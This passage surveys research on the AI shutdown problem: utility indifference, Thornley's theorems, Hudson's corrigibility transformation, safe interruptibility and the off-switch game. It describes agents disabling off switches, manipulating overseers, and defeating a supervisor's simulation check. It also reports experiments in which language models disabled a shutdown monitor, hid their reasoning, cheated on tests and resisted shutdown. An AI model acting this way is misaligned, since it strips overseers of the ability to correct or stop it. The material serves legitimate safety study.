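The arm looks attractive because the formula conditions on the absence of a press, and that absence is evidence of heads. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed replacing the condition with the do() operation, which sets the button's state by fiat. Taylor examines a version of this in the post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Apart from a constant factor, the agent maximises

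**q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)]**

where q is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.

Taylor describes a mechanism that would have this effect. A hidden random device almost always does nothing. With a tiny probability it jams the button so that nobody can press it, and with the same probability it presses the button. The agent receives utility only in those two rare cases, U_N when the button is jammed and U_S when the device presses it. The agent sees the button but not the device, so it must base its actions on whether the button is pressed. In both cases, pushing or guarding the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to do either.

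The new formula fixes the coin example. Setting the button to "no press" does not change the odds of heads, so the agent expects 5 from the coin with or without the arm and has no reason to build it. The formula also fixes the choice of software for most values of q. With q = 1/2, software that obeys shutdown scores 6.5 and software that ignores it scores about −495, because a compensating term no longer cancels the damage. When q is very close to 1, the weight on U_S is nearly zero and the original failure returns.

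But the formula gives the agent a reason to maintain only part of the shutdown system. The agent benefits if a press leads to a safe shutdown, but it gains nothing from a working connection between the overseer's hand and the button, because her hand makes no difference in the rare cases that count. For the same reason, it still has no incentive to tell her what she would need to know.

Taylor identifies two further problems:

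- The agent accepts bad bets. It acts as if the button's state had nothing to do with whether anyone pushes it. With q = 1/2, it would take a bet that pays 2 if the button stays up after someone pushes it and costs 1 if the button goes down, assuming that both utility functions value the winnings equally. In reality it would almost always lose.
- The agent has reason to prevent resistance. If people push the button and it jams, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The jammed case is one of the two that the agent cares about, so it gains by making sure beforehand that people won't do this, for instance by manipulating them.

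Taylor says both happen because the agent ignores nearly all the situations it will face, which distorts its beliefs about how the button relates to the people around it.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) generalizes the causal method and shows how an ordinary rare event can replace the hidden device. In its example, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands only to people it judges to be over 18, and it later earns a point for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. Staff check 1% of the people the robot hasn't checked, and it loses a point for each mistake they find. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband.

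Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to let drinks affect the reward only when staff have checked the customer's age. The robot then gains a point for serving an adult and loses a point for serving a minor. It cannot influence customers' ages or which customers staff check, so it gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. The method requires an event that the agent can neither influence nor distinguish from the one the designers care about. A shutdown button that a capable agent can study and tamper with may not provide such an event.

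### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks how much of the problem remains under weaker assumptions. He considers an agent with preferences over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The choice affects only the probability of a press.

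Thornley's first theorem says that an agent that prefers the button to stay up will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one. It has six premises:

- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present actions.
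- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it is indifferent between them.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
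- **Better Chances.** It prefers X to Y exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of X to a higher chance of Y.

The argument depends mainly on the last premise. Trying to prevent a press moves probability from shutdown to continued operation, so an agent that prefers continued operation also prefers trying. Thornley doubts that giving up Backward Induction or Better Chances would help, because an agent without Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead and an agent without Better Chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty.

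The first theorem would be harmless if useful agents had no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that they usually do. It adds Completeness, the premise that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent discovers zero to five facts over a short or long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between three facts on a short trajectory and two on a long one, it must prefer three on a long trajectory to three on a short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. Of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, it has a preference in at least 30.

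Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent, meaning one willing to accept less now for more later, may tamper with the button even when it has to give something up to do so. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it does not care whether it shuts down straight after the first step or runs for one more step and finds nothing. It must then prefer finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts and shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to avoid the shutdown.

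The general version combines Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence with the assumption that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and the time of any shutdown. Whenever the agent would trade utility now for utility later, it will also give up utility now either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. More patient agents will give up more. Completeness leaves three cases. An agent that prefers continuing will give up utility to continue, one that prefers shutdown will give up utility to be shut down, and one that is exactly indifferent will do either, depending on which trade is offered, because any improvement to one side breaks the tie.

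These theorems don't apply to utility indifference, because its correction changes with the agent's options, which violates Option Set Independence. Designers could also try to train an agent to dislike tampering with the button, which violates the third premise of the first theorem. Thornley doubts that they could ever be confident that the training had worked. An agent trained not to block one person's access to the button might still build a decoy button, make threats or copy itself, and even an agent with a general aversion to tampering might do it if it had enough to gain.

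### Preferences with gaps

Thornley finds it more promising to give up Completeness. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between two options, slightly improving one always makes the agent prefer it, but an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference after the improvement. For example, someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music may still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds a small bonus.

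Thornley's later proposal applies this to shutdown by giving the agent preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The fact-finder still prefers five facts to four when both trajectories are short or both are long, but it has no preference in any of the 36 pairs that combine a short trajectory with a long one. Given a choice between finding 101 facts by avoiding shutdown and finding 50 and shutting down, it prefers neither.

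Such an agent has no single optimal value. If one number measured how good each trajectory was, a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two would need equal numbers, because the agent has no preference between them. The short trajectory and a long one with five facts would need equal numbers for the same reason. The two long trajectories would then have equal numbers, although the agent prefers five facts to two. Each length has a best value, but no common scale allows comparison between lengths. The difference B − A in the gain from blocking is therefore undefined whenever blocking would change how long the agent runs.

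A missing preference doesn't settle what the agent will do, so it needs a further rule for choosing across a gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a paper from June, examines one such rule, which Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained into reinforcement learning agents in small gridworlds. They want the agent to choose at random between the available lengths and then do as well as it can within the chosen length. They measure the two parts separately:

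**Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)**

**Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × (coins expected at length l)/(most coins obtainable at length l)**

Here L is the length of the episode, and the agent's task is to collect coins. Neutrality is highest when every length is equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent with high Usefulness can still collect far less than it could have. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short episode, or press a button that extends the episode and collect nine. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages five coins, while an ordinary agent always extends it and gets nine. Both have a Usefulness of 1. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long episode increases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. In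 this gridworld, the button delays shutdown, so the lost coins are arguably an intended consequence of neutrality. The objection is stronger when an agent has a legitimate reason to take longer over a job.

Hudson (2026) also argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that comparing only trajectories of the same length could make an agent unsafe. Such an agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as guaranteed, so it could make plans for the time after the command.

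### Paying for a hypothetical refusal

Hudson's own proposal keeps complete preferences and changes what the reward measures. He treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal and calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were certain to survive every update sent through designated channels. His transformation turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one as follows:

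1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend anything on other ways of preventing one.
2. Reward each action, at the moment the agent chooses it, with the long-run value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. Give no weight to later rewards.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, whenever the agent chooses to accept updates.

In the machine example, one step of work followed by undisturbed running is worth 10. A step spent on disabling the switch earns nothing, and the work that follows is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The new rewards are therefore:

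| Action for this step | Refusing a stop | Accepting a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 9 + δ |

The agent does its task and accepts being shut down. It receives the bonus for being willing to accept a shutdown, whether or not one occurs, so it has no reason to provoke one. A shutdown still reduces what the agent achieves under its original goal, but its reward no longer depends on that loss.

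Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible as long as the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to the agent having a particular goal. Until the first update request, the corrigible agent also performs as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. This second result assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. The comparison could change if overseers treated the two agents differently because of their goals, though Hudson expects this to favour the corrigible agent.

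Another theorem concerns interruptions in the middle of an action. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, the only goals that never give it a reason to avoid such interruptions are those that reward the choice of an action rather than its consequences. The agent's behaviour then depends on the accuracy of the predictions behind those rewards, and in a realistic system a neural network would have to make those predictions.

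The transformation handles some failures of utility indifference better than others. Hudson extends it to successors by penalising the creation of agents that do not accept updates, and proves that the extended version works. But the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and he leaves a full definition of that list to later work. He also relies on the original goal to make the agent keep people informed and to ensure that shutdown does no harm. The transformation doesn't discourage actions that prevent updates without any loss to the agent, so designers would have to make sure that disrupting the channel always causes it some loss.

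Hudson tested the idea in two gridworlds, one based on Leike and colleagues' environment with an interruption cell and a button that disables it. In that gridworld, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did. He also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal of passing the tests and knew that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When told to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, as the theory predicts, because the transformation does not change the original goal. The models received the transformed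 goal in a prompt, so the experiment shows that they can follow a description of it, but not that training would instil it.

### Whether shutdown is as hard as the theorems suggest

Thorstad questions how much these theorems support claims of existential risk. He focuses on the narrower problem of designing competent agents that shut down on request when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. In his view, Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. For example, a dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it found in the street but still drop it when told to.

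Thorstad adds a step to Thornley's model in which a person can ask the agent to shut down before it chooses what to do about the button. The request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose continuing is worth 10 normally and −10,000 in a catastrophe, while shutdown is worth 6. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, continuing is worth about 9 and it prefers to continue. If the request raises its estimate to 1 in 1,000, continuing is worth about 0 and it prefers to shut down. The agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. It would then not be indifferent between complying with a request and evading it, so the third premise of Thornley's theorem would fail.

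Thorstad also discusses experiments on whether models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad considers the maths experiment weak evidence that models would resist when the stakes are catastrophic, because the task involved no serious harm and the instructions were unclear. All three models date from 2025, so neither result settles how newer ones behave.

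The argument about requests depends on what the agent values. In the numerical example, the agent changes its mind only because the catastrophe is a loss under its own utility function. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction and concludes that it should drug them. Even if it understands that people want it to stop, it will resist, because stopping makes things worse by its own measure. Thorstad replies that it is a long way from imperfect alignment to an agent so unconcerned with human preferences that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thornley's theorems don't establish how likely such an agent is.

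## Interrupting an agent while it learns

The compensation schemes above deal with an agent that can already work out what it would lose by being shut down. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, and people may have to interrupt them many times during learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes the rewards that follow and shifts its policy towards the actions that have produced the most reward. If interruptions reduce the reward from an activity, the agent can learn to avoid that activity without having any concept of an overseer or an off switch.

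*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the length of the trips, the average reward for outdoor work is then 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the owners have chosen the right reward function, and ask how to stop the interruptions from changing what the robot learns.

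### Overriding the agent's own choice

In Leike and colleagues' warehouse, an interruption is something that happens to the agent after it acts. Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a temporary change in how the agent itself behaves. Their model has three parts:

- The **initiation function**, I, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the agent's history so far. It might be 1 when an operator sends a signal by remote control, or when the robot reaches the edge of a cliff.
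- The **cap**, θ, is a probability that can change over time. At each step, an interruption starts with probability θ × I.
- The **interruption policy** chooses the agent's actions during an interruption. It might stop all movement or back the robot away from the edge.

If π is the agent's own policy, it takes action a with probability

**θI × π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)**

where π_INT is the interruption policy. Neither θ nor I describes how often people press the button. They give the chance that the agent responds once somebody has pressed it. With I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent ignores one press in ten.

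The button is designed to fail sometimes because a learning agent has to explore. If the operator always stopped the robot at the same doorway, the robot would never find out what lies beyond. Capping the probability of interruption at θ leaves it some chance of getting through. Orseau and Armstrong require θ to rise towards 1, so that failures become rarer as the agent learns.

### What the agent should learn

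A safely interruptible agent must still learn what would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again, no matter how often operators keep interrupting it.

The exact definition compares two ways of continuing from the same point. Take the history that the agent has produced so far, interruptions included, and suppose there are no more interruptions. One continuation follows the best possible policy, and the other follows the agent's own policy π. Then π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of caps rising to 1 for which

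**(value of the best policy from here) − (value of π from here) → 0**

with probability 1 as time passes. In a weaker version, only the average of this difference over time has to approach zero.

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short route with a reward of 10 or by a detour with a reward of 8. An operator stops the agent on half of its trips by the short route, and it gets no reward for those trips.

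| | Short route | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with no further interruptions | 10 | 8 | Short route |
| Average return actually received | 5 | 8 | Detour |

A safely interruptible agent settles on the short route and earns 5 per trip. An agent that maximises the return it actually receives takes the detour, which blocks the operator from stopping it. In the formula for the gain from blocking, q is 1/2, B − A is 10 and the cost c is 2, so the gain is 3. Safe interruptibility does not change this gain, so the agent would still do better with less human influence. But it learns to choose as though the interruptions did not exist.

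That choice can also leave the people in charge worse off. If it keeps raining half the time, the warehouse owners get an average of 0.5 from a robot that keeps going outside and 0.6 from one that stays in. The definition fits best when the interruptions are temporary, or when the owners have a reason not to count them as part of the job.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that a policy which is optimal given the interruptions can fail to meet the definition of safe interruptibility. Their example is an MDP with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Staying in the starting state is worth 1.8. Moving to the other state is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if the agent is interrupted there at least half the time. The optimal policy given the interruptions is therefore to stay, so the agent is never interrupted but remains 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum forever.

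### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms that differ in a single term. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how much the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

**Q-learning: Q(s, a) becomes (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]**

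**Sarsa: Q(s, a) becomes (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × Q(s′, next action taken)]**

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next.

Suppose the short route has a doorway where going on earns a reward of 10, stopping earns 0, and an interruption makes the agent stop. Both algorithms start with a correct estimate of 10 for the short route, with α = 0.1 and no discounting. After one interruption, Sarsa lowers its estimate to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Q-learning computes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 and stays at 10. As the interruptions continue, Sarsa's estimate approaches 5, and well before that it falls below 8 and the agent switches to the detour. Q-learning learns from the interruptions that stopping at the doorway earns no reward, but this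 does not change the value it gives to going on.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in any finite MDP with bounded rewards in which the agent can get from every state to every other. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often while its own policy gradually shifts to choosing only the actions with the highest estimated values. Under these conditions, interruptions affect how often the agent visits each state but not the values its estimates converge to.

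Sarsa lacks the property, but a slightly modified version, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, has it. When Safe Sarsa updates an estimate, it draws the next action from the agent's own policy and ignores the one imposed by the interruption. At the doorway, it nearly always draws "go on", so the estimate for the short route returns to 10. Neither algorithm needs the compensating reward that utility indifference uses.

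The condition on exploration limits how quickly θ can rise. One schedule that satisfies it sets θ to 1 − 1/log t after t steps, so the agent still ignores about 7% of button presses after a million steps and nearly 5% after a billion. Designers can reduce these figures by replacing the numerator 1 with a smaller constant, but the agent then explores more slowly where people interrupt it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. With less frequent interruptions, θ could rise faster.

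Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, object that designers would have to find a workable schedule by experiment. In their alternative, pressing the button disconnects the agent's sensors and controls from the robot and connects them to a simulation, where the agent keeps working and earning reward while the operator steers the real robot to safety. Reconnecting the agent is harder, because the robot may now be far from its work and the agent would lose reward while getting back. A frozen copy of the agent therefore drives the robot back while the original stays in the simulation. The original takes over from the copy when the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received.

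This avoids the need for a button that sometimes fails, but it requires a very accurate simulation. The agent can learn that the button makes things worse if the task is harder in the simulation, or can learn to seek interruptions if the task is easier there.

Orseau and Armstrong also apply their definition to an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every computable deterministic environment, but that no computer could run. They prove that a slightly modified version has the weaker form of safe interruptibility, and they offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to protect its reward. The result shows that great ability alone need not lead to resistance, but it depends on placing the override inside the agent, so that the agent never has to account for it in its model of the world.

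### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues ran an early test of the prediction in 2017, in the warehouse with the interruption cell and the button. Their hidden measure of intended behaviour counts only the episodes without an interruption, when walking to the button wastes steps. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the policy it follows, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions. Rainbow's result was an exception, as both agents generally scored poorly on the hidden measure.

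Rainbow's success depended on which action the software recorded. In the interruption cell, the agent tries to move left, but the mechanism makes it move up instead, so it stays where it is. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation so that Rainbow learned from "up", the action it actually took. If the software records "left" instead, the agent learns that moving left fails half the time, and it again treats the interruption as part of the environment. At the doorway, Q-learning would also take the detour if it recorded each interruption as "went on and received nothing", because its estimate for going on would fall to 5.

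In *Parenting* (2019), an agent passes the same test in a different way. It learns from a person who compares clips of possible behaviour and would never favour one in which the agent avoids human interruption. After 50 queries, the agent's preferred policy did not include pressing the button in any of 100 trials. Rainbow leaves the button alone because interruptions don't enter its estimates, whereas this agent has learned from the person's preferences not to press it.

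### Modified-action MDPs

Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions depend on the agent's history. A supervisor might also inspect the agent's policy, or run it in a simulation, before deciding whether to let it act. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover such cases with a modified-action MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with one extra component, an action selection function:

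**P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π**

In an ordinary MDP, the probability that the agent executes action a is the probability that its policy π gives to a. In general, it can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. The framework also describes faulty motors, limits on permitted actions and physical damage to the agent.

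An agent can respond to overrides in two ways. It can move to states where overrides constrain it less, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to prefer such policies an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy to avoid triggering an override, for example by making a neural network look harmless to someone inspecting it. They call a tendency to do this an adversarial policy incentive.

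The agent's incentives depend on the equation that its learning algorithm is designed to satisfy. In an ordinary MDP, the objectives in the table below all lead to an optimal policy, but they lead to different policies when the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose.

| What the algorithm estimates or maximises | Example | Seeks states with fewer overrides? | Shapes its policy to avoid overrides? |
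|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward actually received | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Value if the best next action follows | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value if the agent's own next choice follows | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Value of the next action as executed | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many policies and keep those that score well, so anything that affects the score, including an overseer, influences which policies they keep. Q-learning ignores the overrides because its equation does not include P_A and is the same as for the MDP without overrides. Virtual Sarsa works the same way as Safe Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary version, accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, and in some environments its equations have no solution.

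Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal policy for the environment without overrides if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A supervisor who always blocks some action violates this condition. The results also contradict the explanation that algorithms are affected by overrides because they are on-policy, meaning that they learn about the policy they are following, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores overrides.

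The paper's main experiment tests a supervisor who relies on simulation. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other place. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. The reward for completing the task properly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

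Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs of ten million steps. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
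| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy beats this by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality, which defeats the supervisor's check. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do worst by their own reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the most preferable, because their constant failures show the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

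Langlois and Everitt also ran the four algorithms on slightly modified versions of two gridworlds from Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch environment, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa alternated between the two strategies, which they attribute to a fixed learning rate.

The other gridworld places a bottle of whisky between the agent and its goal. Drinking it brings a small reward, but from then on random moves replace 90% of the agent's choices, mostly taking it away from the goal. Here the results were reversed. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores an overseer's override also ignores damage to the agent's own ability to act, because in both cases the executed action differs from the chosen one.

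Designers can sometimes get both cases right by choosing which action the software records. If it records the action that the drunken agent meant to take, the effect of the whisky becomes part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the bottle. This works only for changes that depend on the agent's choice in its current state, so it would fail for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

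Policy-gradient methods, a third family of algorithms, fit neither pattern. They adjust the agent's action probabilities directly, making actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, on a choice among actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa ignored the override and always chose the action worth 1, averaging −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the action worth −1, so that the override would pick better ones, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to later work, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether designers can easily make policy-search algorithms safely interruptible.

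### Several learners

When several agents learn together, one agent can learn from the interruptions of another. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, despite a small penalty for doing so, because this keeps Adam from braking.

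Orseau and Armstrong's definition is hard to apply to several agents, because what is optimal for one depends on what the others do, and the agents may never settle on stable policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which has two conditions. First, the agents must still be able to explore everything as θ rises to 1. Second, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update must not depend on θ.

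Whether a group of Q-learners meets the second condition depends on what each agent observes. In a simple game described by El Mhamdi and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if the choices match. Suppose both have settled on 0, and an operator then forces the second agent to play 1 in half the rounds. If the first agent tracks only its own choices, its estimate for playing 0 drops from 1 to 0.5. If it keeps a separate estimate for each pair of choices, the estimates stay correct, because (0, 0) still earns a reward of 1 and (0, 1) still earns 0. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents of this second kind, called joint action learners, meet the condition and that agents tracking only their own choices do not.

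Keeping an estimate for every combination of actions becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. The simpler agents can avoid the problem if they all receive a signal when an interruption occurs, so that they can discard that round. In the example, the first agent's estimate then returns to 1.

Discarding data can easily introduce its own bias. If an operator interrupted a delivery robot only after it had started to skid, and the robot discarded the data from those occasions, it would never learn about ice. The proof avoids this problem because the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the agents' actions, not on what happens next. Even then, interruptions can change how often the agents try each action. In a game with two stable outcomes, such as both agents playing 0 or both playing 1, this may make them more likely to settle on one of the two.

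### An interruption the agent does not value

An agent that ignores interruptions, like one with utility indifference, has no reason to keep the overseer able to make them. If the robot on the short route could save a little power by dropping its radio receiver, it would learn to do so under Q-learning. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) therefore treats the property as a subproblem of corrigibility. The property requires only that the agent not learn to avoid interruptions, which is much weaker than requiring it to help people correct it.

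An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again also cannot prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot whose operators switch it off at two o'clock every night. The operators would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand, and Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution.

The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa also don't cover permanent shutdown, since a machine that never restarts cannot get from the stopped state to any other. They apply to agents that keep a separate estimate for every state and action, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks for later work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current language models and found that they mostly complied with requests to stop, but that none did so in every scenario.

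Q-learning and Sarsa also don't use the information an interruption could give about the task. The operator may be stopping the robot at the doorway because the floor beyond it is unsafe. Sarsa learns only that the short route yields less reward than it used to, and Q-learning sends the robot back to the doorway on the next trip. An agent could treat the operator's decision as evidence about which route is better only if it were uncertain about what she wants.

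## The off-switch game

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot is meant to maximise the human's utility function but has only an uncertain estimate of it, because she can't write it down correctly. She can still judge a particular action when the robot proposes it, and she can switch the robot off. Unlike a Q-learning or Sarsa agent, a robot in this position can treat a press of the off switch as evidence that it was about to do the wrong thing.

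### Moves and payoffs

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first, by acting at once, waiting for her decision or switching itself off. Acting at once bypasses her, for instance by disabling the switch, and switching off is worth 0. Both players receive the same payoff:

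| Robot's move | She presses the switch | She lets the action proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is then

**Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)**

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the most the robot can expect if it decides alone, either by acting or by switching itself off. The robot does better by deferring when Δ is positive.

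Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Since switching off is worth 0, a robot that has to decide alone will act.

### A person and a coin

If a biased coin replaces the human and allows the action with probability p regardless of U, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This never exceeds the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot never gains by waiting. In the example, if the coin allows the action 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting immediately.

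Uncertainty about the reward makes no difference in an ordinary MDP, because the agent can act as if the average reward were the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this works only if the agent can never learn more about the reward. An off switch held by someone who knows the reward breaks that assumption, because the agent can learn from whether they press it.

A rational human lets the action proceed when U is at least 0 and presses the switch when U is negative. In the example, she allows the action 80% of the time, as the coin does, but she presses the switch only when U is −20. Waiting for her is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, twice as much as acting.

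In general, if the human is rational, waiting yields the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be below E[U] or 0, and Δ cannot be negative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting sometimes does better than acting, sometimes does better than switching off, and never does worse than either. Δ is then strictly positive, and waiting is the only optimal move.

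Δ is the smaller of the expected benefit from cases where the action is good and the expected harm from cases where it is bad. Here these are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good still has an incentive to wait, but it falls to 0.2 because the expected harm is only 0.01 × 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that will hear an answer before choosing can expect

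**sum over answers of P(answer) × (value of the best option given that answer)**

and this is at least the value of the best option without the answer. The reason is that the agent can always ignore what it hears and do what it would have done anyway. In the off-switch game, the human's decision tells the robot whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

The robot may be uncertain about facts rather than about the human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot could know her utility function exactly but lack a fact she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. The theorem also covers this case, as long as she knows everything relevant to U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the robot also has information she lacks, it may gain by disabling the switch even when she is perfectly rational.

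### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the human give the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Wrongly stopping a good action loses 10, and she does this with probability 0.8e. Wrongly allowing a bad one loses 20, with probability 0.2e. Waiting is therefore worth

**8 − 8e − 4e = 8 − 12e**

This equals 4 when e is 1/3. Above that error rate, the robot serves her better by acting without her. She now sometimes presses the switch to stop good actions, and the gain from blocking her is 12e − 4 when blocking carries no penalty. The gain goes from negative to positive as the overseer becomes less reliable, even though the robot's aim has not changed.

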